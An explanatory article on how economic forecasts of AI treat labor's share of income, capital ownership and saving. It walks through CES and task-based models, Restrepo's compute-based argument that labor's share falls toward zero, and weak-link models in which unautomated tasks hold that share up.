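# How AI growth forecasts treat labor's share of income and who owns the gains

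## Labor share, ownership and consumption: the accounting

Economists who forecast how artificial intelligence will affect growth usually report its effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. What a household can live on also depends on how income is divided between labor and capital, who owns the capital, and how much of their income the owners spend rather than save. The labor share is the fraction of income that pays for work, including wages, benefits and the labor part of self-employment income. The rest, called the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software, land and firms, and includes pure profit.

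Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, gives the example of an economy that produces $100 of output. Companies pay $60 to workers and earn $40 in profits. They pay $20 of that to shareholders as dividends and spend the other $20 on new equipment. The labor share is 60 percent, and households consume $80.

This economy might have ten households, each earning $6 in wages. If they own the companies equally, each has an income of $10, consumes $8 and adds $2 to its wealth. If one household owns every company, it has an income of $46 and consumes $26, while the other nine each earn and consume $6. GDP, the labor share and total consumption are the same in both cases.

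### The wage identity

The labor share is the total wage bill divided by output. Rearranging that definition gives

average wage = labor share × output per worker.

This is arithmetic, so it holds in every model and every year. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) rely on it throughout their model of the US economy to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. They wrote the paper for The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic.

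Suppose the average worker produces $100,000 a year and the labor share is 60 percent, so the average wage is $60,000. AI then raises output per worker by 32 percent, to $132,000, while the labor share falls to 45 percent. The new average wage is 0.45 × $132,000 = $59,400, about 1 percent lower than before. Capital income per worker rises from $40,000 to $72,600.

Wages can still rise when labor's share falls. With 32 percent more output per worker, the wage falls only if the share drops below 60 ÷ 1.32, or about 45.5 percent. If the share had stopped at 50 percent, the wage would have risen to $66,000. If output per worker had doubled while the share fell to 45 percent, the wage would have been $90,000.

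How much workers gain depends on whether "worker" includes people who lose their jobs. The 32 percent and 45 percent figures come from the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues. The 32 percent is for total GDP, relative to the path the economy would take without AI. Total labor income in that scenario ends up only 0.5 percent above the no-AI path. But unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, so fewer people share that income, and the average wage of those who still have jobs is 9.7 percent higher.

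### Marginal products and the elasticity of substitution

The identity does not explain why the share moves, so economists use a production function, a formula that gives output (Y) for any quantities of capital (K) and labor (L). The marginal product of labor is the extra output from one more unit of labor with capital held fixed. In a competitive market the wage settles at this level, because a rival firm could profitably hire away anyone who earns less. Likewise, the rental price of capital settles at capital's marginal product. If doubling both inputs doubles output, payments to labor and capital add up to all of output and leave no pure profit. Firms with market power can pay both less and keep the difference as profit, which becomes a third share of income.

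Suppose the capital stock doubles and the number of workers stays the same. Owners have twice as many machines to rent out, but each earns less because machines are less scarce. Whether capital's share of income rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If the elasticity is below one, the inputs are called gross complements, and the price of the more plentiful input falls by proportionally more than its quantity rises, so its share of income falls. If the elasticity is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes, and the more plentiful input gains share. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, illustrate this with consumer spending. People spent a smaller part of their incomes on food as it became plentiful, but a larger part on factory-made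 goods as these became plentiful and displaced handmade ones.

The standard formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, in which the elasticity ε is the same at all quantities:

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

The number a is the weight on capital. Multiplying each input by its marginal product and taking the ratio gives

capital income ÷ labor income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)^ρ.

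More capital per worker lowers the ratio when ε is below one (ρ is negative) and raises it when ε is above one (ρ is positive). When ε is exactly one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), and capital's share equals a regardless of how much capital there is.

With a = 0.4 and one unit each of capital and labor, output starts at 1 and the labor share at 60 percent. Capital then doubles.

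With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. The ratio of capital income to labor income halves, from 2/3 to 1/3, and the labor share rises to 75 percent. Output is 1 ÷ (0.4/2 + 0.6) = 1.25, and the wage rises from 0.60 to 0.94.

With an elasticity of substitution of 2, ρ is 0.5. Doubling capital then raises output from 1 to (0.4 × √2 + 0.6)² = 1.36. The ratio of capital income to labor income rises from 0.67 to 0.94, so labor's share falls from 60 to 51.5 percent. The wage still rises, from 0.60 to 0.70.

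| Elasticity | Output | Labor share after | Wage | Income per unit of capital, before depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +25% | 75% | +56% | −61% |
| 1 | +32% | 60% | +32% | −34% |
| 2 | +36% | 51.5% | +17% | −18% |

The wage rises in every row, but it rises least where output rises most. For the same investment, a higher assumed elasticity gives higher output and a smaller share of it for labor.

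Economists disagree about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a later version of their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put today's value at no more than one. Karabarbounis calls it one of the most controversial parameters in economics and leans toward a value above one for the long run. He imagines an industry with two firms, one that uses only labor and one that uses only capital. Neither firm can swap one input for the other, but if the capital-using firm becomes more productive and customers move to it, labor's share of the industry's income falls, just as it would if a single firm replaced workers with machines. This is a good reason to distrust low estimates from individual firms or industries as a guide to the whole economy, but it does not establish that the economy-wide elasticity is above one.

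### The stable share, and models built to match it

For much of the twentieth century, labor in the industrial countries received roughly two-thirds of income and capital one-third. In 1939 John Maynard Keynes called this stability "a bit of a miracle". Nicholas Kaldor listed it in 1957 among the basic facts of economic growth, but Robert Solow wrote a year later that it "may be an optical illusion".

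Theorists mostly sided with Kaldor and built models that reproduce a constant labor share. They either set the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at one, or kept it below one and assumed that all technical progress makes labor more productive. In the second case, the effective supply of labor keeps pace with the capital stock in the long run, so the shares settle down. Anyone who uses such a model to forecast the effects of AI, and changes only the speed of progress, will get a stable long-run labor share because the model was built to produce one. The US share has drifted down since the Second World War, by an amount that depends on how it is measured.

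### Tasks, automation and new work

Another limitation of a plain CES function for modeling AI is that technology can make capital or labor more productive but cannot change which tasks machines can do. Task-based models can represent this change. In these models, output comes from many tasks, and firms assign each one to people or capital, whichever is cheaper. Automation moves tasks from people to capital.

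Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a simple model that Joseph Zeira published in 1998. If ten equally important tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas fashion and capital performs four of them, capital's share is 40 percent. Automating one more task raises it to 50 percent, even if nobody builds another machine. In the CES formula, this amounts to raising the weight a, which lowers the labor share whatever the elasticity.

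Zeira's version implies that two centuries of automation should have steadily raised the capital share, but the share was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo propose that people invent new tasks for labor about as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead suggest that tasks are gross complements and spending shifts toward the ones that people still perform.

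Korinek and colleagues distinguish two ways of using AI on a task such as reviewing contracts. Under augmentation, a worker does the review faster with AI's help. Under automation, an AI system does the review alone, and the payment counts as capital income. If a review costs $100 in wages and AI reduces the cost to $70, the saving is $30 in both cases. Under augmentation, the remaining $70 is still labor income. Under automation, it goes to the system's owners, and labor loses the full $100. In their model, the economy-wide productivity gain is also the same, to a first approximation, whether firms automate or augment, so an estimate of that gain does not determine the labor share.

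Their model also has a term for new tasks, which return some work to people. They take their historical benchmark from Acemoglu and Restrepo, who estimated that the United States created new tasks about as fast as it automated existing ones from 1947 to 1987, and about half as fast over the following thirty years.

### Income by factor and income by person

Labor and capital are types of income, and one person can receive both. A nurse who owns a house or some shares receives capital income, and a chief executive's salary counts as labor income. How much a rising capital share increases inequality between people therefore depends on who owns the capital.

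Milanovic (2017), in *Increasing Capital Income Share and Its Effect on Personal Income Inequality*, works this out with the Gini coefficient, a measure that is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 (or 100, on the scale he uses for his data) when one person has all of it. The Gini of total income breaks down as

G = (labor share × R_L × G_L) + (capital share × R_C × G_C).

When one percentage point of income moves from labor to capital, the overall Gini changes by 0.01 × (R_C × G_C − R_L × G_L). Here G_L and G_C are the Ginis of labor income and capital income, and R_L and R_C measure how closely a person's rank in each kind of income matches their rank in total income.

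For the United States, Milanovic gives a Gini above 80 for capital income and around 40 for labor income, using data that are now more than a decade old. If the ranks matched perfectly, each percentage point of income that shifted from labor to capital would add about 0.4 points to the overall Gini, so a fifteen-point shift would add about 6. If R_C were only 0.5, the shift would have no effect. An unequally distributed source of income can even reduce overall inequality. Unemployment benefits have a Gini above 90 because few people receive them in a given year, but they reduce inequality because the recipients are mostly poor. If everyone held an equal amount of capital, a rising capital share would not increase income inequality.

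Historical evidence is mixed on whether a higher capital share goes with greater income inequality. In *Capital Shares and Income Inequality*, Erik Bengtsson and Daniel Waldenström studied fifteen advanced economies, some of them back to the mid-nineteenth century, and found that the top 1 percent usually took a larger share of income when the capital share was higher. They stress that this link can change with technology, institutions and the make-up of personal incomes. Milanovic used household surveys from forty-three countries since the 1970s and found that the capital share had a negligible effect, while the growing concentration of wages accounted for most of the rise in inequality. The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Milanovic's study covers a shorter period and measures inequality across the whole population after taxes and transfers.

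Atkinson and Lakner (2021), in *Capital and labor*, used US tax records to show that high capital income and high labor income have increasingly gone to the same people since the 1980s, after a period in which the association weakened. *Homoploutia* (2020) also describes a growing overlap between Americans with high capital incomes and those with high earnings. Capitalists and workers are less distinct classes than they were, but because the overlap is at the top, a larger capital share still widens the gap between rich and poor.

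### Consumption, saving and the representative household

Owners do not consume all they receive. If the companies in Karabarbounis's $100 economy paid out $30 in dividends and invested $10, households could consume $90 this year instead of $80, from the same production. Some economists leave investment out of income because it is not consumed, which would put the labor share in the original example at 60/80, or 75 percent. Karabarbounis objects that the $20 of investment brings its owners future returns, and that their welfare depends on everything they will consume over time, so one year's consumption understates how well off they are.

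Saving also affects how the labor and capital shares change over time. Milanovic acknowledges that if owners spent all their capital income, capital would not grow relative to output, so the capital share could not rise in this way. He considers this a remote possibility because people with large capital incomes reinvest most of them.

Many growth models avoid questions of ownership and saving by assuming a representative household, one average household that does all the work, owns all the capital and consumes everything that is consumed. The ten households with equal shareholdings behave like this. If their wages fall by a dollar and their profits rise by a dollar, their total income does not change. The assumption can be harmless in a forecast of total output. If every household saves the same fraction of every kind of income, total saving depends only on total income, so ownership does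 not affect growth.

Research that Trammell and Korinek cite finds that people who live mainly on wages currently save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital. A shift of income toward capital can therefore change total saving, and with it the capital stock and output. Aghion and colleagues rule out this effect by fixing the investment rate. Korinek and colleagues let the capital stock respond to its rental price without modeling anyone's decision to save. Because some of the capital may come from abroad, they do not specify how output is divided between consumption and investment.

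## The case that full automation takes labor's share toward zero

An economy can invest part of each year's output in more machines, but it cannot add workers that way. As long as capital and labor are gross complements, labor's growing scarcity protects its share of income. In the latest version of their survey (*Annual Review of Economics*, 2026), Trammell and Korinek conclude that if AI makes capital a gross substitute for labor, growth would accelerate dramatically and the labor share would fall toward zero.

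### Output in proportion to capital

The simplest case is perfect substitution, in which machines can do everything that people do:

Y = A·K + B·L

Each of the K units of capital produces A and each of the L workers produces B, so labor's share is B·L ÷ (A·K + B·L). If capital keeps growing and the workforce does not, the share approaches zero.

Growth accelerates because investment no longer runs into diminishing returns. Today, a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them. With full automation, twice as many machines produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gives the resulting growth rate as

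growth = investment share × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation.

Suppose $2 of machines produces $1 of output a year, the economy invests 30 percent of its output, and 5 percent of the machines wear out each year. Growth is then 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.05, or 10 percent a year. If machines become twice as productive, growth rises to 25 percent. If machines kept improving steadily, the growth rate would keep rising. Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving would not fall fast enough to prevent this.

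Trammell and Korinek find one way to combine rapid growth with a stable labor share. Robots might build more robots without human help, while consumer goods still require both people and machines. If the elasticity of substitution in making consumer goods is exactly one and capital's weight is 0.4, labor keeps 60 percent of what people spend on those goods, however many robots there are. If the robot stock then grows by 20 percent a year, consumption grows by 8 percent. They set this case aside because it depends on an elasticity of exactly one. With a higher elasticity the labor share falls, and with a lower one the shortage of labor holds back consumption.

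The argument holds even if robots never get cheaper. A robot that costs ten times as much as the worker it replaces will match the worker's cost after about 116 years if wages grow by 2 percent a year and the robot's cost stays the same. New kinds of work do not prevent robots from replacing workers, because people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that match all of them can do the new tasks too.

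### A vanishing share and a vanishing wage

Wages can hold steady or rise even as labor's share falls toward zero. The CES economy from the previous section started with a wage of 0.60 and a labor share of 60 percent. If its capital grows 100-fold and the elasticity is 2, the labor share falls to 13 percent, but output grows 21-fold and the wage rises to 2.76. With perfect substitution, output grows about 41-fold, the share falls to 1.5 percent and the wage stays at 0.60. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same skills as the locals leave wages unchanged once the capital stock has caught up, and immigrants with different skills raise the locals' total wages.

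Wages can also fall if owners find robots so profitable that they stop investing in the equipment that makes workers productive. In one of the survey's examples, equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people. If robots improve by 10 percent a year in that example, wages fall unless the technology that workers use improves by more than 5 percent a year.

The limited supply of land and other natural resources could also lower wages. Trammell and Korinek put these resources' share of income at no more than 5 percent today. If that share stays fixed while machines replace people, capital's share rises from 33 to 95 percent and labor's still goes to zero. But as more machines use the same land, each one adds less to output. If machines are perfect substitutes for workers and only machines improve, the wage goes to zero too.

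### Automating research

AI could also automate research while people remain necessary for producing goods. Labor would then probably keep a positive share of income. The effect on growth is less certain, because new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. One estimate that Trammell and Korinek use implies that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by only a third of a percent. If AI let the economy turn output directly into research, a 1 percent gain in productivity would allow 1 percent more research, which would raise productivity by another third of a percent, then a ninth, with each further gain smaller than the last. Long-run growth would be one and a half times as fast as before and would still depend on population growth.

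Other evidence points to stronger feedback. The corresponding figure is about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software, high enough for growth to be self-reinforcing if nothing else limits it. However, some experiments must be run in sequence, and AI researchers may need data that only real-world economic activity generates. Companies may also invest less in innovation if a competitor's next invention will soon make theirs obsolete.

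Automating research could make full automation arrive sooner. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, at 10^15 operations per second, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. A temporary burst of research on this scale might be enough to develop machines that can do the remaining production work.

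### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the same conclusion about the labor share with a task-based model in which compute, the economy's stock of computing power, takes the place of capital. He assumes that compute grows without limit and that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute.

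The compute needed to automate a task may be finite but still very large. Restrepo includes physical work among the tasks that can be automated, since computers can control machines, and he counts the energy as part of compute. He also includes therapy and medical care, arguing that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch.

He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or its marginal value, also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while both its amount and its marginal value stay bounded. He suggests hospitality, crafts, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

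The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the paper in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell equates bottlenecks with work whose elasticity of substitution is one or less, but Restrepo's definition is broader. In a CES economy with an elasticity of 2, the marginal value of a fixed amount of labor keeps rising as capital grows, so labor is a bottleneck there too. That value stops rising only if capital and labor are perfect substitutes.

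### Why compute and labor become additive

In a simple example, an economy has two kinds of work, paperwork and repairs, and its output is the square root of their product. Both kinds of work are bottlenecks. The economy has 100 workers, each of whom can do one unit of either. An AI system needs one unit of compute to do a unit of paperwork and four to do a unit of repairs.

| Compute | Output | Wage | Labor share |
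|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 1,100 | 1.00 | 9% |
| 40,000 | 10,100 | 1.00 | 1% |

With 100 units of compute, AI does all the paperwork and people do all the repairs. As compute grows further, repairs become scarce and the wage rises. When it reaches 1, a repair by AI costs the same as a repair by a person, because it takes four units of compute worth 0.25 each. From then on AI does repairs as well, and output becomes

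output = 0.25 × (compute + 4 × workers).

Under full automation, compute and labor add together in production instead of multiplying each other. One more worker adds as much output as four more units of compute, so the wage stays at 1 however much compute the economy acquires. Restrepo proves that production takes this additive form for any starting production function with constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output). Workers end up in the job where replacing them would take the most compute, and they earn the value of that compute.

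Comparative advantage leads people to specialize in repairs, but AI does both repairs and paperwork. If AI left repairs to people, output with 4,000 units of compute would fall from 1,100 to 632, because there would be far too few repairs to match the paperwork. Economists find the same pattern of specialization when a small country trades with a very large one.

People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves. Fortune (2026) reported this as the message of Restrepo's paper, saying that most human work will escape automation because it is not important enough to replace. Restrepo does raise this possibility, but it would not stop labor's share from falling. Musicians, for example, would keep their work only while they earned less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. Total wages therefore have a fixed ceiling, and labor's share goes to zero as output grows.

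Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would have without AI. He argues that a representative group of workers could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what such a group produced before AI. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they must earn at least that much. In the example, the wage is 1.00 with abundant compute and 0.50 with none.

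In an extension, Restrepo lets AI do scientific work too, and growth remains exponential. Trammell and Korinek get explosive growth from similar assumptions because in their models extra output funds more machines, whereas Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given.

### How much compute it would take

Restrepo's model puts a ceiling on the labor share once AI can do all work:

labor share ≤ human compute ÷ (total compute + human compute).

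Human compute is the computing power needed to replace every worker. Restrepo uses estimates of the brain's computing power, which range from 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second. With five billion workers at 10^16 each, human compute is 5 × 10^25 operations per second.

| Total compute (operations per second) | Ceiling on labor share |
|---|---|
| 10^21 | 99.998% |
| 5 × 10^22 | 99.9% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 50% |
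| 5 × 10^26 | 9% |
| 5 × 10^27 | 1% |

Restrepo's figure of 10^21 for the current total is too low for 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which about 16 million were probably running. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, or about twice that at lower precision, so the chips sold total about 2 × 10^22 operations per second. Epoch AI reports on its *AI chips* page that capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total at the end of 2026 would be about 5 × 10^22, fifty times Restrepo's figure.

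The ceiling is still 99.9 percent, so it does not yet constrain anything. Total compute would have to grow another thousandfold to lower it to 50 percent. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, this would take about seven years, until early 2034, and the ceiling would fall to 9 percent in 2036. Starting from 10^21 instead would add about four years.

Other assumptions matter more. If replacing a worker takes 10^15 operations per second, the ceiling reaches 50 percent in late 2031. If it takes 10^18, this happens around the start of 2039. With 10^16 per worker but compute growing only 1.5-fold a year, it happens in about 2044. More efficient software would reduce the compute needed per worker and bring all these dates forward.

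These dates are not forecasts of the labor share. The ceiling applies only once AI can do all the work, and the actual share may be well below it. The number of operations in a brain is also only a rough guide to what an AI system would need to do a particular person's job, especially a physical one.

Compute also probably can't grow a thousandfold at this pace. In 2024, the US spent about $0.5 trillion on information-processing equipment, in an economy of $29 trillion. Increasing that spending sixtyfold would use up all of GDP, so most of the growth would have to come from cheaper computing or a much larger economy.

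### Which assumptions carry the result

In *Discussion*, their published comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that he assumes the growth of compute instead of explaining it. They cite data showing the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. Graphics chips kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Automation may also remain too expensive long after it becomes possible. According to one estimate they cite, human labor will stay cost-effective for decades in tasks that computer vision can already do, even if automation costs halve every year.

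Recent data are consistent with compute growing fast but remaining scarce. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI separately estimates, with great uncertainty, that demand is growing about tenfold a year and may be outpacing supply. When compute is expensive, replacing workers costs more, so labor's share falls more slowly.

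If compute stopped growing, the labor share would settle above zero. The share can therefore reach exactly zero only if compute grows without limit, but a large finite amount of compute is enough to make it very small. Benzell thinks there is a more than 90 percent chance that the share will fall to between 5 and 20 percent within a century of AGI. He puts the chance that it will drop below 1 percent at less than 10 percent.

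Thompson and colleagues also question constant returns to scale, since rare minerals and other materials could limit growth even when AI does all the work. This objection weakens Restrepo's claim about wages more than his claim about the labor share. Income would go to whoever owns the scarce materials, so labor's share would still shrink. But people in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy, and might no longer be able to produce what they did before. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AI to expand the supply of such resources.

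The discussants also object to Restrepo's claim about wages because he compares full automation with an economy that has no automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose when the rest of the work is automated. In the example economy, if compute reaches 4,000 before anyone works out how to automate repairs, the wage is 3.16. When AI learns to do repairs, output jumps from 632 to 1,100 and the wage drops to 1.00. Workers lose two-thirds of their pay, though they are still better off than with no AI. In Restrepo's own analysis, such drops can occur when compute is plentiful and automation has been held back by a lack of better algorithms. When compute is the limit, he finds that total wages rise smoothly, although some workers' wages fall for a time.

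Competitive pricing matters more for Restrepo's assurance that workers as a group do not lose than for the labor share. Thompson and colleagues warn that AI owners could gain enough political power to keep wages below what workers contribute. Employers with market power would make labor's share even smaller. To keep the share from vanishing, pay would have to grow as fast as compute, and workers would soon cost many times as much as the AI systems that could replace them. Competition would not raise pay that much, though a law or a strong union might.

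The conclusion depends most on the premise that AI can do all work at a finite cost. Thompson and colleagues doubt this for sports, where the value comes from watching people compete, but they also show that AI only needs to do some set of tasks that can sustain growth without the others. Sports would then keep the labor share up only if they were a bottleneck. Restrepo doubts that they are in his slides *We Wont Be Missed*, because they compete with AI-generated entertainment. He adds that even a priceless art form would support growing wages for only a select few.

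If AI could never handle one bottleneck, labor's share would not fall toward zero. If repairs always required people, the example economy with 40,000 units of compute would produce 2,000 instead of 10,100. But the wage would be 10 instead of 1, and labor would still receive half of all income.

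## The case that unautomated tasks hold labor's share up

In the paperwork-and-repairs economy, labor keeps exactly half of all income when AI cannot do repairs, because the example sets the elasticity of substitution between paperwork and repairs at one. If the two kinds of work are instead gross complements, with an elasticity below one, labor's share rises as AI does more paperwork.

### Weak links

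Suppose 100 workers do all the repairs, AI does all the paperwork, and the elasticity between the two is 0.5. With equal weights, the CES formula becomes

output = 2 × paperwork × repairs ÷ (paperwork + repairs).

| Paperwork done by AI | Output | Income of AI's owners | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 16.5 | 1.65 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 2.0 | 1.96 | 99% |

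In the last row, AI does a hundred times as much paperwork as in the first, but the price of paperwork is about 2,500 times lower, so AI's owners earn a twenty-fifth as much. Nearly all spending goes to repairs. Output can never exceed 200, because there are only 100 workers to do the repairs.

A higher labor share does not always mean higher pay. With an elasticity of one, 10,000 units of paperwork would give an output of 1,000 and a wage of 5. Workers would receive half of income instead of 99 percent, but their wage would be more than twice as high.

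Economists call a task that limits total output in this way a weak link. The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger (Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), offers computers as evidence. A chip now holds tens of millions of times as many transistors as in the early 1970s. Yet the share of US private-sector income that goes to the owners of computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computers also took over many new tasks in those years, which should have raised their share, so falling computer prices must have more than offset this. But the figures come from a December 2024 data release and miss most of the recent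 spending on AI data centers. The share can also rise for several years during an investment boom, as it did in the late 1990s.

### How labor can keep its share while its tasks disappear

In the example, people keep one of the two tasks forever. In reality, machines keep taking over tasks, which raises capital's share, while automated goods keep getting cheaper, which lowers it. Aghion and colleagues work out how these two forces combine. If β is the fraction of tasks that machines do and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, their model gives

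capital income ÷ labor income = [β/(1 − β)]² ÷ (K/L).

Suppose machines go from doing 50 percent of tasks to doing 75 percent. The term in brackets rises from 1 to 3, and its square from 1 to 9. If capital per worker also grows ninefold, the shares do not change.

If firms automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the tasks left to people shrink toward nothing. In one simulation, labor still ends up with about two-thirds of income, because the same number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks and customers spend more on each one. William Baumol described a similar pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, shrink as a share of the economy, while services with slow productivity growth take up more of it.

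The two-thirds figure depends on the assumed pace of automation. A faster pace would give labor less, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that economists do not know enough about automation to say which pace to expect.

### Measuring seventy years of automation

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have since tried to measure that pace. The March 2026 draft of their *Past Automation and Future A.I.* covers the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, along with farming and four other industries. Their task-based model has an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks.

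They start from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labor cannot explain, and split it up as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement).

The baseline covers growth from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources. The term in parentheses is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs.

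To separate the two, they needed to know how fast firms automated, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

The key assumption is that firms automate tasks that use at least as much labor, on average, as the tasks they leave to people. The justification offered is Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as calculation, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking.

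The productivity of labor, adjusted for changes in its share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 points, which leaves baseline growth of about −0.1 percent. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's average share was 35 percent, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people, a lower bound because of the assumption about labor costs. The gap is at least 3.2 points in farming and 9.5 in the computer industry.

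These numbers depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates, which the paper calls a "heroic measurement". If firms actually automated at half the estimated rate, the lower bound for the private sector drops from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950 but the machines already in use had kept improving. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of reaching 42 percent. In this model, capital's share has held up only because machines have continued to take over new tasks.

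### What happens when one kind of work becomes free

The same model gives a formula for how much output would rise if AI did some tasks in unlimited quantities:

new output ÷ old output = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)),

where s is the share of GDP that now goes to those tasks and σ is the elasticity between tasks. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent, and with 0.3 by less than 1 percent. If cognitive work makes up a third of GDP, unlimited amounts of it would raise GDP by 19 percent with an elasticity of 0.3. With an elasticity of 0.75, GDP would more than triple.

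Labor's share would fall in the cognitive-work case, even though tasks are strong complements, because income goes to whatever is scarce, which can be buildings and machinery as well as people. Labor starts with two-thirds of income, half of it for cognitive work. Once that work is free, income is split equally between other workers and capital, so labor's share falls to 50 percent. Total labor income falls by about 11 percent, despite the larger economy. If the displaced cognitive workers moved into manual jobs, there would be more labor relative to equipment in those jobs, and labor's share would fall further until investment caught up.

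### Three futures

In their simulations of the future, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over research as well as production, so automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. In the slower of two versions, machines improve at the rate they have in the private sector since 1950. In the faster one, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Each version has three possible endings, depending on what happens to the last tasks that people do.

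| What happens to the last tasks | Labor share | Long-run growth, slower version | Long-run growth, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines take over all of them | Falls to 0% | Explosive, after 2100 | Explosive, before 2060 |
| They dwindle but never disappear | Stays near 63% | Rises very slowly toward 19% a year | Explosive |
| People always do 3% of tasks | Rises to 100% | Falls to about 0.5% a year | Falls to about 0.5% a year |

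In the slower version, the growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026), which summarizes a talk on an earlier draft, puts infinite income about two centuries away under full automation. Infinite income is impossible, but it marks the point at which growth in the model accelerates without limit.

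In the faster version, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the historical US rate. If growth departs from its historical rate later than 2020, those dates shift later too.

Jones updated his numbers in slides from May 2026, which show growth of 13 percent in the faster version. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) dates that growth to 2040 and gives the newer version's elasticity between tasks as 0.2.

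When people keep a few tasks forever, labor eventually receives all the income, but growth depends on how fast people get better at those tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, infinitely productive machines on 95 percent of tasks would multiply output by only about 3.6.

In the middle case, labor's share stays near 63 percent even when growth explodes, so a forecast of explosive growth does not by itself imply that labor's share will vanish. The result depends on how steeply machines' productivity falls on the hardest tasks, and Jones and Tonetti choose that slope to match past capital shares. By their own formula, the parameter values they list imply a long-run capital share of 41 percent, not the 36 percent they report. At 41 percent, growth would eventually explode in the slower version as well. They mark the draft as preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

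### Evidence on the elasticity

All of this requires an elasticity of substitution between tasks well below one, but economists have mostly estimated the elasticity between capital and labor in a whole industry or economy.

Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, collected 2,419 US estimates of this elasticity from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They found that the estimates differ mainly because researchers make different assumptions about technological change. When labor's share changes as wages rise, researchers have to decide how much of the change comes from firms responding to wages and how much from new technology.

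Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, analyzed 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias, for comparisons between countries, and for studies that left out the equation linking capital's price to its marginal product. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval and of 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young.

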